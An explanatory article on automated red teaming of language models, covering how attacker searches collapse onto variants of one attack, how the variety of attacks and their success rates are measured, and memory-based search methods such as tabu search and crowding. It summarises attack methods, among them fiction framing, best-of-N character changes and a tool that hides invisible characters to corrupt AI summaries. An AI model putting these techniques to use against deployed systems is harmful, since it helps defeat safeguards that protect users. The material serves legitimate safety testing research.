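# Keeping automated red-teaming attacks diverse: novelty archives, duplicate removal and their effect on attack success

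## Automated red teaming and why its attacks repeat

Red teaming a language model means testing it by looking for inputs that make it behave harmfully or break its rules. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations that the United States military ran in the 1960s to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. The language model under attack is called the target model. A failure may be an insult, private data copied from the training text, or usable help with a crime. Developers look for such failures before release so that they can fix them.

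At first people wrote the attacks by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 such attacks from early work at the AI company Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the expense of human testers limits the number and variety of test cases. It cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and took down within 16 hours, after users provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages. Microsoft said afterwards that it had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

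The case for automation has grown stronger since then, because language models now read email, browse the web and edit code, and each use gives attackers another way in. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that human teams struggle to keep up with all the types of attack. It also describes the aim of red teaming as finding as many different ways to break a system as possible. Programs are good at producing many attacks but have had more trouble producing different ones.

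### The loop and its score

Most automated red teaming runs in a loop. An attacker, often itself a language model, proposes a prompt. The program sends the prompt to the target model, and a judge (a model or classifier) scores whether the response counts as a failure. The program then keeps or discards the prompt, or adjusts the attacker, and begins again. Each pass uses one query to the target and one call to the judge, so every search has an evaluation budget, which is the number of times it may query the target and score the response.

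The loop's results depend on the judge's accuracy. Perez and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognise offensive replies, and warned that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased. False alarms waste effort, but people can check them afterwards. Missed failures are worse because nobody reviews them. A search that tries to raise the judge's score will also drift towards whatever the judge wrongly scores high.

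The usual summary of results is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the judge finds a failure. The rate can differ considerably depending on which of the two is counted. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained three attackers and tested each on 26 harmful requests, with eight attempts per request. At the end of training, the first attempt succeeded for between 58% and 81% of the requests, depending on the attacker. For all three attackers, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded for every request, a rate of 100%. Neither rate measures variety, so an attacker that sends one working attack eight times in slightly different words can score as well as an attacker with eight separate methods.

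### How an evolutionary search works

Many red-teaming programs run the loop as an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure modelled on breeding. The algorithm keeps a population of prompts and gives each one a fitness, the score that the search is designed to raise. It selects the fitter prompts as parents and drops the weaker ones. It then makes new prompts, called children, by altering one parent (mutation) or combining two (crossover). It scores the children, adds the best to the population, and repeats the cycle for a set number of generations.

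*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) describes a typical example. The search starts from 100 questions and runs for 50 generations. A prompt's fitness is the toxicity of the target's response, scored from 0 to 1 by Google's Perspective API, an automated moderation service. A language model creates new prompts by paraphrasing a parent prompt, replacing a word in it, translating it into Hindi and back, or merging two parents (crossover). The new prompts are readable and still resemble their parents, whereas random changes to the letters would mostly produce gibberish.

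Shelar and Desell compared twelve such operations and found that each produced children that scored lower, on average, than the parent or parents they were measured against. The typical loss was 0.06 or 0.07. Mutation therefore makes prompts worse on average, and the search advances only because it generates many children and keeps the few that improve.

### Why the loop narrows

A small invented example shows how this reduces variety. Suppose a population holds ten prompts, nine scoring 0.2 and one scoring 0.5. The search breeds ten children from the best prompt, and each scores 0.44, or 0.06 less than its parent. The search then keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts among parents and children, which are the 0.5 prompt and nine of its children, so a single round removes every other line of descent.

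Real searches are noisier than this and usually choose more than one parent, but selection pushes them in the same direction. It compares prompts only by score, so it favors the ninth copy of a good attack over the first rough version of a different one. Mutation does not restore the lost variety, because paraphrasing a prompt or swapping a word leaves the child close to its parent in topic and method. The search has also discarded the prompts from which it might have reached a distant attack in a few steps. Each query used on another variant of the same attack is one fewer for finding a different attack, and the score does not reveal the problem while the variants keep succeeding. This narrowing of the search to variants of one successful attack is called mode collapse.

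Some ways of generating new prompts from earlier ones strengthen the tendency to repeat. One ToxSearch operation shows the language model the ten most toxic prompts found so far, with their scores, and asks for another. About 15% of the valid new prompts it produced reached the top tier, a much higher share than for any other operation. However, its new prompts also fell furthest below the comparison score on average, and Shelar and Desell suspect that the operation may worsen overfitting.

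Attackers trained by reinforcement learning have no population, but their attacks become less varied for much the same reason. Each time a prompt earns a reward, training makes the attacker more likely to write that prompt and others like it. More of its next attempts are then similar prompts, which earn more reward.

### The invisible question

In the classic demonstration, from 2022, Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker was the same model with different instructions. They first had it write half a million questions without any special training. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

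They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. If *r* is the judge's probability that a reply is offensive, the reward was −log(1 − *r*), a quantity that keeps climbing as *r* approaches 1 and so pays extra for near-certain success. Perez and colleagues expected this to cause collapse, and they added a counterweight to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = α × (drift from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

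The drift term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger α keeps the attacker closer to that model's varied output but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

At α = 0.3, the smallest value tested, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. But 78% of all the questions it wrote, successful or not, contained the word "invisible". It repeatedly asked, in different wordings, what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Several of the methods, including the human one, formed a frontier on which none beat another on both difficulty and variety.

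That looks like a simple trade of variety for success, at least for one chatbot and one kind of harm. The drift penalty keeps the attacker near its starting point but does nothing to make its attacks differ from one another. Later researchers addressed variety more directly. Tava's survey of the field mentions curiosity-driven red teaming, which adds a novelty objective, and Rainbow Teaming, which searches for a collection of attacks that are each good and differ from one another.

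### Collapse in newer systems

The problem persists with stronger models. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other and found that the variety of attacks tended to collapse. Tava tried to reproduce this by rewarding the attacker only for success. After 24 rounds of attacker training, the average distance between numerical representations of the meaning of attacks written for the same request had fallen to 61% to 63% of its original value. First-attempt success rose from 4% or less to more than half in every run.

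One family of attacks, requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals, grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. But a different family had made up 53% at the start, so the attackers partly shifted from one dominant family to another, and in the third run no family made up more than a third of successes at the end. The attacks also grew longer, which by itself reduces the distances between them. Allowing for length, Tava puts the remaining spread at 68% to 72%. The narrowing is probably real, though smaller than the first figure suggests, and most of the late attacks were not close copies of one another. Tava trained no comparison attacker with a reward for variety, so the experiment cannot show whether the attackers could have succeeded as often without the narrowing.

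*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports the same behaviour at a much larger scale. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders at once helped, because an attack that worked on one often failed on another, so the attacker had to look for each defender's particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues call the single-defender runs preliminary and give no figures for them.

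In all these cases the attacker collapsed onto something that worked, but a search can also collapse onto prompts that fail. Shelar and Desell mention that early versions of ToxSearch, which kept a population of fixed size, quickly converged on a single topic and found no toxic responses. The search had narrowed to the best of a poor set of prompts and had no others left to start again from. They replaced the fixed size with a threshold that counts every prompt scoring at least 70% of the current best as elite, however many there are, so near-duplicates from one topic cannot crowd out the rest. Their account of the early versions is a single sentence with no measurements, but it is relevant to the trade-off between novelty and attack success, because the lack of variety seems to have made the search less successful as well.

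### What repetition costs the tester

A collapsed search finds fewer kinds of failure, and each kind may need a different repair. Among the failures their untrained attacker found, Perez and colleagues identified groups in which the chatbot accepted a questionable premise or gave vulgar answers to harmless personal questions. They traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training text, which a developer could delete. An attacker that kept asking about invisibility would probably not have led them to that joke.

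Developers also train the target on successful attacks to teach it to resist. Wallace and colleagues argue that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. A narrow attacker produces that kind of dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that collapse may limit a defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks, and Tava did not test the trained defenders on attacks from outside the experiment. Narrow attacks plausibly leave defenders weaker, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

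False reassurance is perhaps the most serious risk. Suppose the developers of the Gopher chatbot had fixed its responses to the invisibility question and then rerun the attacker without retraining it. Nearly four in five of the tests would have concerned a weakness that no longer existed. The attack success rate would probably have dropped steeply, and the chatbot would have looked much safer even though its other faults remained.

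Testers therefore have good reason to want variety, but forcing it can lower the success rate, because a query diverted from a working attack to an untried one may well fail. The Gopher results suggest a trade-off between success and variety, but other evidence is more mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also produced more varied successes. It is therefore unclear from these results whether a search can enforce novelty without losing effectiveness.

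## Measuring how varied a set of attacks is

To find out whether novelty reduces effectiveness, a tester has to measure both. Researchers mostly agree on how to express success, but they have perhaps a dozen measures of variety, and the choice of measure can change which of two programs looks better. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found that two common measures ranked the systems RainbowPlus and ToxSearch-S in opposite orders, and they advise against reducing variety to a single figure. Much of the disagreement between measures comes from different ideas of when two attacks are the same.

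### Four levels of sameness

Two prompts can match in exact text, wording, meaning or effect. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a chatbot's rules forbid jokes about lawyers. Sending "Tell me a joke about lawyers" twice, perhaps with different capitals, repeats the exact text. Adding "good" before "joke" keeps nearly the same wording. "Know anything funny on attorneys?" has the same meaning but shares almost no words with the first prompt. A request about lawyers and a request about judges might draw the same reply, in which case they match in effect and the developer has found one failure rather than two.

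A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a joke the next. The level that matters depends on the purpose. A developer repairing the model cares most about effect, while someone building a filter for incoming prompts cares about wording and meaning. Researchers usually measure wording and meaning, the two middle levels. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) sorts the popular definitions of diversity into overlap between word sequences and distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

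The tester must also decide which prompts to include, because a program that sent random text would score very well on variety but find no successful attacks. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore measured variety only among prompts whose replies scored above a toxicity threshold, and repeated the measurement at several thresholds. Shelar and Desell instead took the 50 highest-scoring distinct prompts from each run. This keeps the sets equal in size but includes weak prompts if a run found fewer than 50 real successes.

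### Exact text

The simplest measure is the share of prompts that repeat an earlier one:

duplicate share = 1 − (number of distinct texts ÷ number of prompts)

A set of ten prompts with seven distinct texts has a duplicate share of 0.3. Testers usually standardize case and spacing first, so that copies differing only in these still count as duplicates. The calculation takes little compute and needs no language model.

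The share of exact duplicates is also a weak test of variety, because although a high share reliably indicates repetition, a set with a low share can still be repetitive. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied best-of-N attacks, which send many randomly altered copies of one request and succeed if any copy gets through. To merge the copies, the researchers standardised the characters, ignored case and collapsed white space, but the 100 variants of each harmful request remained 100 distinct texts. Exact matching therefore found no duplicates, even though each group of 100 prompts made the same request.

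### Wording

Partial overlap calls for a graded score. BLEU, which comes from the evaluation of machine translation, measures how many of a text's *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the reference:

self-BLEU(X) = (1 ÷ |X|) × Σ BLEU(x, all other texts in X)

Here |X| is the number of texts, and the sum runs over every text x. A score near 1 means that the texts are largely made of one another's phrases, so a lower score means a more varied set. Hong and colleagues averaged over runs of two to five words, and *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) averaged over runs of one to five. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) used single words, which makes "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as identical. Scores from these three papers are not comparable because they use different values of *n*.

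Self-BLEU also tends to rise as a set grows, even if the attacks are generated the same way, because each text has more others to overlap with. A method can therefore look less varied just because it found more successful attacks. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) corrects for this by drawing 100 random subsets of equal size from each method's successful attacks and averaging their scores.

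*DiveR-CT* (2024) adds two measures of variety across a whole collection, which it describes as more robust to differences in length. Distinct-k is the number of different *k*-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences, and entropy-k also reflects how evenly they occur. Distinct-k tends to fall as a collection grows, because common phrases recur.

All the wording measures can overstate or understate how varied a set of attacks is. They score the attorney paraphrase as new, and they score two unrelated requests as similar if both start with the same long introduction.

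### Meaning

Embeddings catch the paraphrase. The distance between two prompts x and y depends on the angle between their embeddings, e_x and e_y:

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(e_x, e_y)

mean pairwise distance = (sum of d over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

The distance is 0 when two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Shelar and Desell call the mean distance over all pairs the semantic spread.

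*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) demonstrates that the mean distance between prompts becomes less sensitive as variety grows. If a large pool is divided equally among *m* unrelated methods, its mean distance is about 1 − 1/*m*. Going from one method to two raises the mean from 0 to 0.5, but going from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. The mean also doesn't show how the prompts are arranged, since a single distant outlier can raise it as much as spreading all the prompts further apart.

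Counting clusters recovers some of that arrangement. Shelar and Desell used DBSCAN, an algorithm that starts a cluster wherever enough prompts lie within a chosen radius of one another and extends it through neighbouring dense areas. They used a radius of 0.25 and a minimum of three prompts. A larger radius merges clusters, and a smaller one splits or dissolves them. DBSCAN labels isolated prompts as noise and leaves them out of the count, although a successful attack far from all the others may be the search's most useful result.

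Embeddings also mix what a prompt asks for with how it asks. Prompts that use the same method on different topics can be far apart, while prompts that use different methods on the same topic can be close together. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar et al., 2026) compares embedding distance with another test of meaning, which checks whether one text follows logically from the other.

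### Effect on the target

A tester can measure variety by comparing replies instead of prompts. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar, 2026) gives each reply eight scores between 0 and 1 from the Perspective API. The distance between two replies is the straight-line distance between their score lists, divided by √8 so that it cannot exceed 1. The scores capture the kind of harm but not the subject, so two replies insulting different people can have the same scores. Refusals also look alike because they mostly score low on everything.

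Zhang and colleagues propose a cruder check for attacks that rely on repeated attempts: dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. They had found that one attack in their own experiment sent the same prompt 100 times to a target they had set to answer without randomness, so all 100 attempts were effectively the same. Every stored reply was genuine, and reading them would not have exposed the error. After they fixed this, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main tests. A low ratio can also occur without such an error, because a filter that blocks a prompt may return the same refusal each time.

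Their experiments also suggest that whether two attacks have the same effect depends on the defence. They tested random character changes and paraphrases against two classifiers that screen prompts, using the same typical number of distinct texts per request for both methods. The paraphrases got past one classifier for 26 fewer of the 100 requests than the character changes did, and past the other for 33 more. The number of distinct texts evidently did not determine how many real chances the attacker had.

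Varied replies do not guarantee varied prompts. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewards an attacker for drawing varied replies, and concluded that this reward does little to vary the prompts.

### Counting categories

If testers can sort attacks into categories, such as topics or types of harm, they can borrow measures from ecology, where the same problem arises in counting species. Let p_i be the share of attacks in category *i*:

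Shannon index: H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Simpson index: D = Σ p_i²

The Shannon index H, calculated here with natural logarithms, rises as attacks spread more evenly over more categories. The Simpson index D is the chance that two attacks, drawn at random with replacement, belong to the same category, so it falls as variety rises. Both are easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of categories, which is exp(H) for Shannon and 1/D for Simpson. Both effective numbers equal the actual number of categories when all categories are equally common.

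Suppose one topic accounts for 70% of a program's attacks and three others for 10% each. Then H is 0.94 and D is 0.52, so the effective number of topics is 2.56 by exp(H) and 1.92 by 1/D. The second figure is lower because squaring the shares gives the dominant topic more influence. Shelar uses a clustering model to find topics in the prompts and reports both exp(H) and the plain number of topics.

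These indices treat any two categories as equally different and ignore variety within a category. They also ignore how well the attacks worked. Quality-diversity search, the approach behind Rainbow Teaming, has two measures of its own. Both need an archive (a store of past attacks) divided into cells, each defined by features such as type of harm and style of attack:

coverage = filled cells ÷ all cells

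QD-score = Σ (best fitness in each filled cell)

Suppose an archive has ten cells and a search fills four of them, with best scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Its coverage is 0.4 and its QD-score, the sum of those best scores, is 3.0. Adding another copy of the best attack changes neither figure, while adding a working attack in an empty cell raises both. But a search that fills six cells at 0.5 each also has a QD-score of 3.0, although it has found no strong attack, so the QD-score should be reported with the coverage and the best scores. Shelar's system aims to raise the same kind of sum, but over groups that form during the search instead of fixed cells. Friedman and Dieng note as a drawback that coverage depends on how finely the cells are drawn.

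"Coverage" has other meanings. Hong and colleagues use it for the share of all effective prompts that a test finds, though the total number of effective prompts is unknown. They observe that a small set of prompts can be very diverse and still miss most of the effective ones. Zhang and colleagues use it for the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once within a fixed number of attempts.

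### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng designed a measure that gives an effective number without categories or a radius. The tester fills a square table K with the similarity between every two of the *n* attacks, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and divides it by *n*. The eigenvalues of the result, λ_1 to λ_n, are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score applies the Shannon formula to them:

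Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The Vendi Score is *n* when all *n* attacks are unrelated, because every eigenvalue is 1/*n*, and 1 when all are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. A pool with 90 copies of one attack and 10 of an unrelated one scores 1.38. When similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the score equals exp(H), so it extends the category count to attacks that are partly alike.

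The result is only as good as the similarity measure, and K must be positive semidefinite so that its eigenvalues are non-negative. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to a family with an adjustable order *q*. Low orders respond more to rare items, while the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends using both a low order and the infinite order, alongside a measure of quality.

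### The AI Security Leaderboard correction

Duplicates also distort estimates of how secure a model is. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled candidate attacks from 67 components and estimated what an attacker would spend to find one that works on at least 75% of the requests in a field such as cybercrime. They give the hypothetical example of two models, each with ten working attacks against it. The attacks on the first are minor variations of a single technique, while those on the second are ten different approaches. Both models have the same number of working attacks against them, but only the second has ten separate weaknesses.

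Their correction starts by removing any component that every candidate contains. The similarity between two candidates is then the number of components they share, divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard overlap). A candidate with components *a*, *b* and *c* and another with *b*, *c* and *d* share two out of four, for a similarity of 0.5. The table R holds these values. Each candidate also has a weight *w*, the estimated chance that it would pass both a quick screening test and a longer confirmation test. Timm and colleagues then calculate two effective numbers:

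N_ind = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

N_eff = (Σw)² ÷ (wᵀRw)

The term wᵀRw is the sum, over every ordered pair of candidates, of their two weights multiplied by their similarity. It includes each candidate paired with itself. N_ind leaves out similarity and is the inverse Simpson index, 1/D, applied to each candidate's share of the total weight. The ratio N_ind ÷ N_eff is the redundancy factor. For ten equally reliable attacks with no shared components, both numbers are 10 and the factor is 1. If all ten have the same components, N_eff falls to 1 and the factor rises to 10. Failed candidates have zero weight, so a large pool of them does not raise the factor.

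Timm and colleagues multiply their cost estimate by this factor, which raises the estimate for a model whose known weaknesses are all variants of one technique. This is plausible for an attacker searching a wide space, where one cluster of working attacks is harder to find than several scattered ones. It is less convincing for the fixed pool in their formula, because an attacker drawing from that pool at random would need the same number of tries on average to find a working attack, however similar the working attacks were to each other. The correction also depends on how finely FAR.AI divided attacks into components, since two components with different names may exploit the same weakness.

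### Two pools with the same average

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Pool A has three attacks that are 0.2 apart and a fourth at distance 1.0 from each of them. Pool B has four attacks, all 0.6 apart. Similarity is 1 minus distance, and all weights are equal.

| Measure | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| N_eff | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Groups at radius 0.25, counting single attacks | 2 | 4 |
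| Vendi Score | 2.52 | 3.26 |

Each pool has six pairs whose distances add up to 3.6, so the mean distance is 0.6 in both. N_eff is also the same, because with equal weights it depends only on the number of attacks and their mean distance. It equals 4² divided by the sum of all the entries in the similarity table. That sum is 8.8 for both pools, so N_eff is about 1.8. The uncorrected count is 4, which gives a redundancy factor of 2.2 in each case.

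The Vendi Score gives the two pools different scores because their eigenvalues differ. Pool A's are 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, so the largest two make up nine-tenths of the total. Pool B's are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The reason is easier to see with the order-2 Vendi Score, which has the same form as N_eff with equal weights but squares each similarity before adding. Squaring makes Pool A's three similarities of 0.8 count for more than Pool B's six of 0.4, so Pool A's order-2 score is 2.04 and Pool B's is 2.70.

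The group count depends on how a group is defined. Shelar and Desell's DBSCAN settings require three prompts to start a cluster, which gives Pool A one cluster and Pool B none, so the ranking reverses. Pool B also may not be the better result for a tester, because its four attacks may all be loosely related versions of one idea, while the outlier in Pool A may reveal a second weakness.

### What the success rate counts

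Repetition also affects the measured success rate, which depends on whether attempts or requests are counted. For example, 100 harmful requests tried in ten wordings each make 1,000 attempts. If one request succeeds in all ten wordings, the success rate is 1% of attempts and 1% of requests. If ten requests succeed in one wording each, the rate is still 1% of attempts but 10% of requests.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026), a study of three Anthropic models, notes that its denominators count attempts, not distinct intents (its term for harmful requests). In one part, testers applied six fixed text transformations to each of 7,826 intents, making 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8. Judges confirmed 80 successes, or 0.17% of attempts. Those successes could have come from as few as 14 intents (0.18%)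 or as many as 80 (1.02%), and the attempt rate would be the same.

Attempts also vary in how much work they involve. The study used a tree search that rewrites its prompts in response to the target's replies, and it counted each search as one attempt. That search succeeded against Opus 4.8 for 8.52% of intents, whereas the 0.17% figure for the fixed transformations is based on single prompts. The adaptive search was still far more effective, since the highest possible figure for the fixed transformations is 1.02%, but the gap may be nearer eightfold than fiftyfold.

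The number of requests that succeed at least once tends to rise with the number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to an older open model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only at the same number of tries. *PersonaTeaming* reports the share of successful attempts, the share of search rounds with at least one success, and a self-BLEU measure side by side. MIRROR, a system that rejects copied prompts before trying them, has a separate rate called Novel-ASR.

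## Search methods that remember what they have tried

An ordinary evolutionary search stores only its current population, so it can generate a prompt it has already dropped and use another query to test it again. Optimisation researchers were working on this problem long before anyone attacked a language model, mostly with schedules, simulated robots and binary strings. Their methods differ in what they store and in whether they use the record to rule a candidate out, lower its rank, or keep competitors from replacing it.

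### Tabu search

Fred Glover, an American operations researcher, introduced tabu search in 1986. It works on one solution at a time and alters it by small changes, called moves. A plain hill-climbing search makes whichever move raises the score most and stops when no move raises it, so it ends on the first peak it reaches, however low. Tabu search keeps going and accepts the best available move even when the score falls. That alone would achieve little, because the best move from a point just below a peak usually leads straight back up. The search therefore keeps a short list of recent moves that it may not undo. Each step runs as follows:

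1. Score every solution that one move can reach.
2. Rule out those whose move is on the tabu list, unless one scores higher than anything found so far.
3. Go to the best of the rest, even if it scores lower than the current solution.
4. Put the reverse of that move on the list, and delete the oldest entry if the list is full.

The exception in step 2 is known as the aspiration criterion. The search needs it because the list holds moves rather than whole solutions. Suppose a program has just swapped a formal greeting for a casual one. For the next few steps, it may not restore the formal greeting in any prompt, even a new one that would work better with it. The exception allows the best of these prompts. But this assumes that scoring a prompt takes little compute. A program that attacks a language model has to query the model to learn whether a forbidden prompt is unusually good, and the list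 was meant to avoid such queries.

Tabu search stops a program from cycling through the same few attempts. Entries in its tabu list expire after a few steps, however, so the search may later return to a region it has left and repeat an earlier attempt.

Wang (2026), in *Out of Sight*, describes a program that uses a softer form of the same idea. CAPE is a content-protection system. It adds invisible characters to a text so that an AI agent which automatically condenses the text gets a damaged summary, while human readers see almost no difference. An evolutionary search decides on the additions, with at most 100 queries per text to the model that does the condensing. It ranks candidates by this score:

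fitness = D + 0.30 S − 0.15 U − 0.10 R

D is the measured damage to the summary, S is the candidate's agreement with patterns that worked on a different model, and U is a penalty for unstable measurements. CAPE records a signature of each pattern that has repeatedly done little damage, covering its fragments, position and approximate length. R, the tabu penalty, is the highest similarity, from 0 to 1, between the candidate's signature and any signature on record.

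A candidate that exactly matches a recorded failure therefore loses 0.10. It still outranks an unpenalised candidate if its damage is more than 0.10 higher and the other terms are equal, so the formula needs no separate exception for very good candidates. The record contains only failures, so CAPE's penalty does not push the search away from its own successes, as a penalty for resembling any earlier attempt would.

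Wang tested CAPE with one component removed or replaced at a time. Replacing the search objective lowered the damage by 26.7%, and removing the scores for individual fragments lowered it by 23.4%. In the discussion, Wang gives no figure for removing the tabu memory and reports only that CAPE underperformed without it. That version still favoured novelty in other ways, including a bonus for untested structures when CAPE chooses which candidates to query. The result suggests that the tabu penalty helped slightly or at least did no harm, but it comes from a single system built for a task other than red teaming.

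### Never scoring the same point twice

A stricter approach is to store every solution the search has tried. Yuen and Chow note in *Non-revisiting Genetic Algorithm* that an evolutionary search often scores the same solution more than once. Scoring is usually the step that takes the most computation, so they propose an archive that eliminates all such repeats. They developed the method further in *A Genetic Algorithm That Adaptively Mutates and Never Revisits* (2009).

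The archive is a binary space partitioning tree. Each branch divides the space of possible solutions in two, until every stored solution has its own compartment. To check a new solution, the algorithm follows the branches to one compartment and compares it with the solution stored there, which is much faster than searching the whole archive. If the two differ, the algorithm scores the new solution and splits the compartment. If they match, it substitutes an untried solution from nearby, so the tree also works as a mutation operator. Compartments are smaller where the search has already tried many solutions, so mutations there are smaller too.

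Yuen and Chow (2009), in *Continuous Non-Revisiting Genetic Algorithm*, argue that storing every solution takes less memory than one would expect. A later version, *Non-revisiting genetic algorithm with adaptive mutation using constant memory* (2016), keeps the archive at a fixed size by removing either random entries or the least recently used ones. Memory is hardly a concern in red teaming, because a million prompts of 300 words each take up about two gigabytes, and querying a model a million times costs far more than storing the prompts.

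Yuen and Chow cite theoretical work on simplified algorithms in which reducing revisits sometimes cut the expected search time from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem. A search over attack prompts has much less to gain from avoiding revisits, because a language model can word one request in practically endless ways and so rarely repeats itself exactly. In the best-of-N experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a non-revisiting search would not have rejected any of the 100 variants of each request.

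The method also assumes that a prompt would get the same score a second time, which is not true of most chat models. A strict ban on repeats would allow just one try of a prompt that works only occasionally.

### A problem with two peaks

Banning repeats might still help indirectly, by preventing copies of one good solution from filling the population. Tobias Friedrich, Pietro Oliveto, Dirk Sudholt and Carsten Witt examined this mathematically in a 2009 paper, and had already issued a technical report on the subject, *Theoretical Analysis of Diversity Mechanisms for Global Exploration* (2008). Their test problem, TwoMax, scores strings of *n* zeros and ones:

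TwoMax(x) = max(number of ones in x, number of zeros in x)

With *n* = 30, a string with 15 ones scores 15, and the all-ones and all-zeros strings both score 30. The scores form two equal hills whose peaks are as far apart as possible, like two equally harmful attacks with nothing in common. Climbing either hill is easy, but it is hard to keep members of one population on both hills long enough to reach both peaks.

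The basic search keeps µ strings. At each step it picks one at random and copies it, flipping each bit with probability 1/*n*. If the child scores at least as well as the worst string in the population, it replaces that string. The 2009 paper made one peak slightly higher than the other and asked whether the search would reach it. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, restates the results for equal peaks, with the goal of finding both:

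| Rule added to the basic search | Does it find both peaks? | Population size µ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never | Much smaller than n/log n |
| No identical strings | Almost never | Much smaller than √n |
| No equal scores | Almost never | Any polynomial in n |
| Deterministic crowding | With probability at least 1 − 2^(1−µ) | Up to any polynomial in n |
| Fitness sharing between whole populations | Yes | 2 or more |
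| Fitness sharing between individuals | Yes | 3 or more |

"Almost never" means that the probability of success within an enormous number of steps approaches zero as *n* grows. For the successful rules, the expected number of steps grows no faster than µ*n* log *n*.

Without a rule to keep the population diverse, the search settles on one peak. Suppose it reaches the all-zeros string first. Each time it picks that string as a parent, the chance that no bit flips and the child is an exact copy is better than one in three. Each copy replaces a lower-scoring string and makes the next copy more likely, until the whole population is identical. To reach the other peak from there, a mutation has to flip all 30 bits at once, and the probability of that is about 1 in 2 × 10^44.

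The ban on identical strings blocks exact copies but not near-copies. The all-zeros string has 30 different neighbours that contain a single 1. Each scores 29, which beats nearly everything still climbing the other hill, so they fill up a small population. Sudholt concludes that this kind of diversity is too weak. The same objection applies to removing exact duplicates in red teaming, because paraphrases of the best attack pass the check and can crowd out other attacks.

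The ban on equal scores fails even with much larger populations. A string with 25 ones and a string with 25 zeros both score 25, so the rule treats them as duplicates and replaces the older with the newer, even though they are on different hills. Once the search reaches one peak, strings from that hill replace those on the other because they easily produce new strings with lower scores. Flipping almost any bit of a string near the peak lowers its score by one, while a string still climbing the other hill has to flip one of its few remaining wrong bits to improve. A red-teaming program that discarded an attack because another had the same toxicity score would make the same mistake.

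### Crowding

In deterministic crowding, a child string competes only with its own parent, rather than with the worst member of the population, and replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. The population becomes µ separate lines of descent that cannot displace one another. Each line is equally likely to end on either peak, so two lines find both peaks with probability 0.5, and ten lines do so with probability 0.998.

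This rule keeps the starting population's variety but never rewards a string for being different. That is enough on TwoMax because half of all random strings start on each hill. Attacks are unlikely to be so evenly distributed. If only one starting prompt in 100 led to a second kind of attack, a search with ten lines of descent would miss it about 90% of the time.

Some variants of crowding can fail to provide this protection. In *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018) studied a variant meant to stop weaker groups from dying out, in which either the parent or the child survives, with chances proportional to their fitness. They proved that on TwoMax it almost certainly fails to score far above a random string, even in exponential time. A parent with 60 ones out of 100 beats a child with 59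 only 50.4% of the time, so selection is almost random. Mutation lowers the score more often than it raises it, so each lineage drifts back towards equal numbers of ones and zeros.

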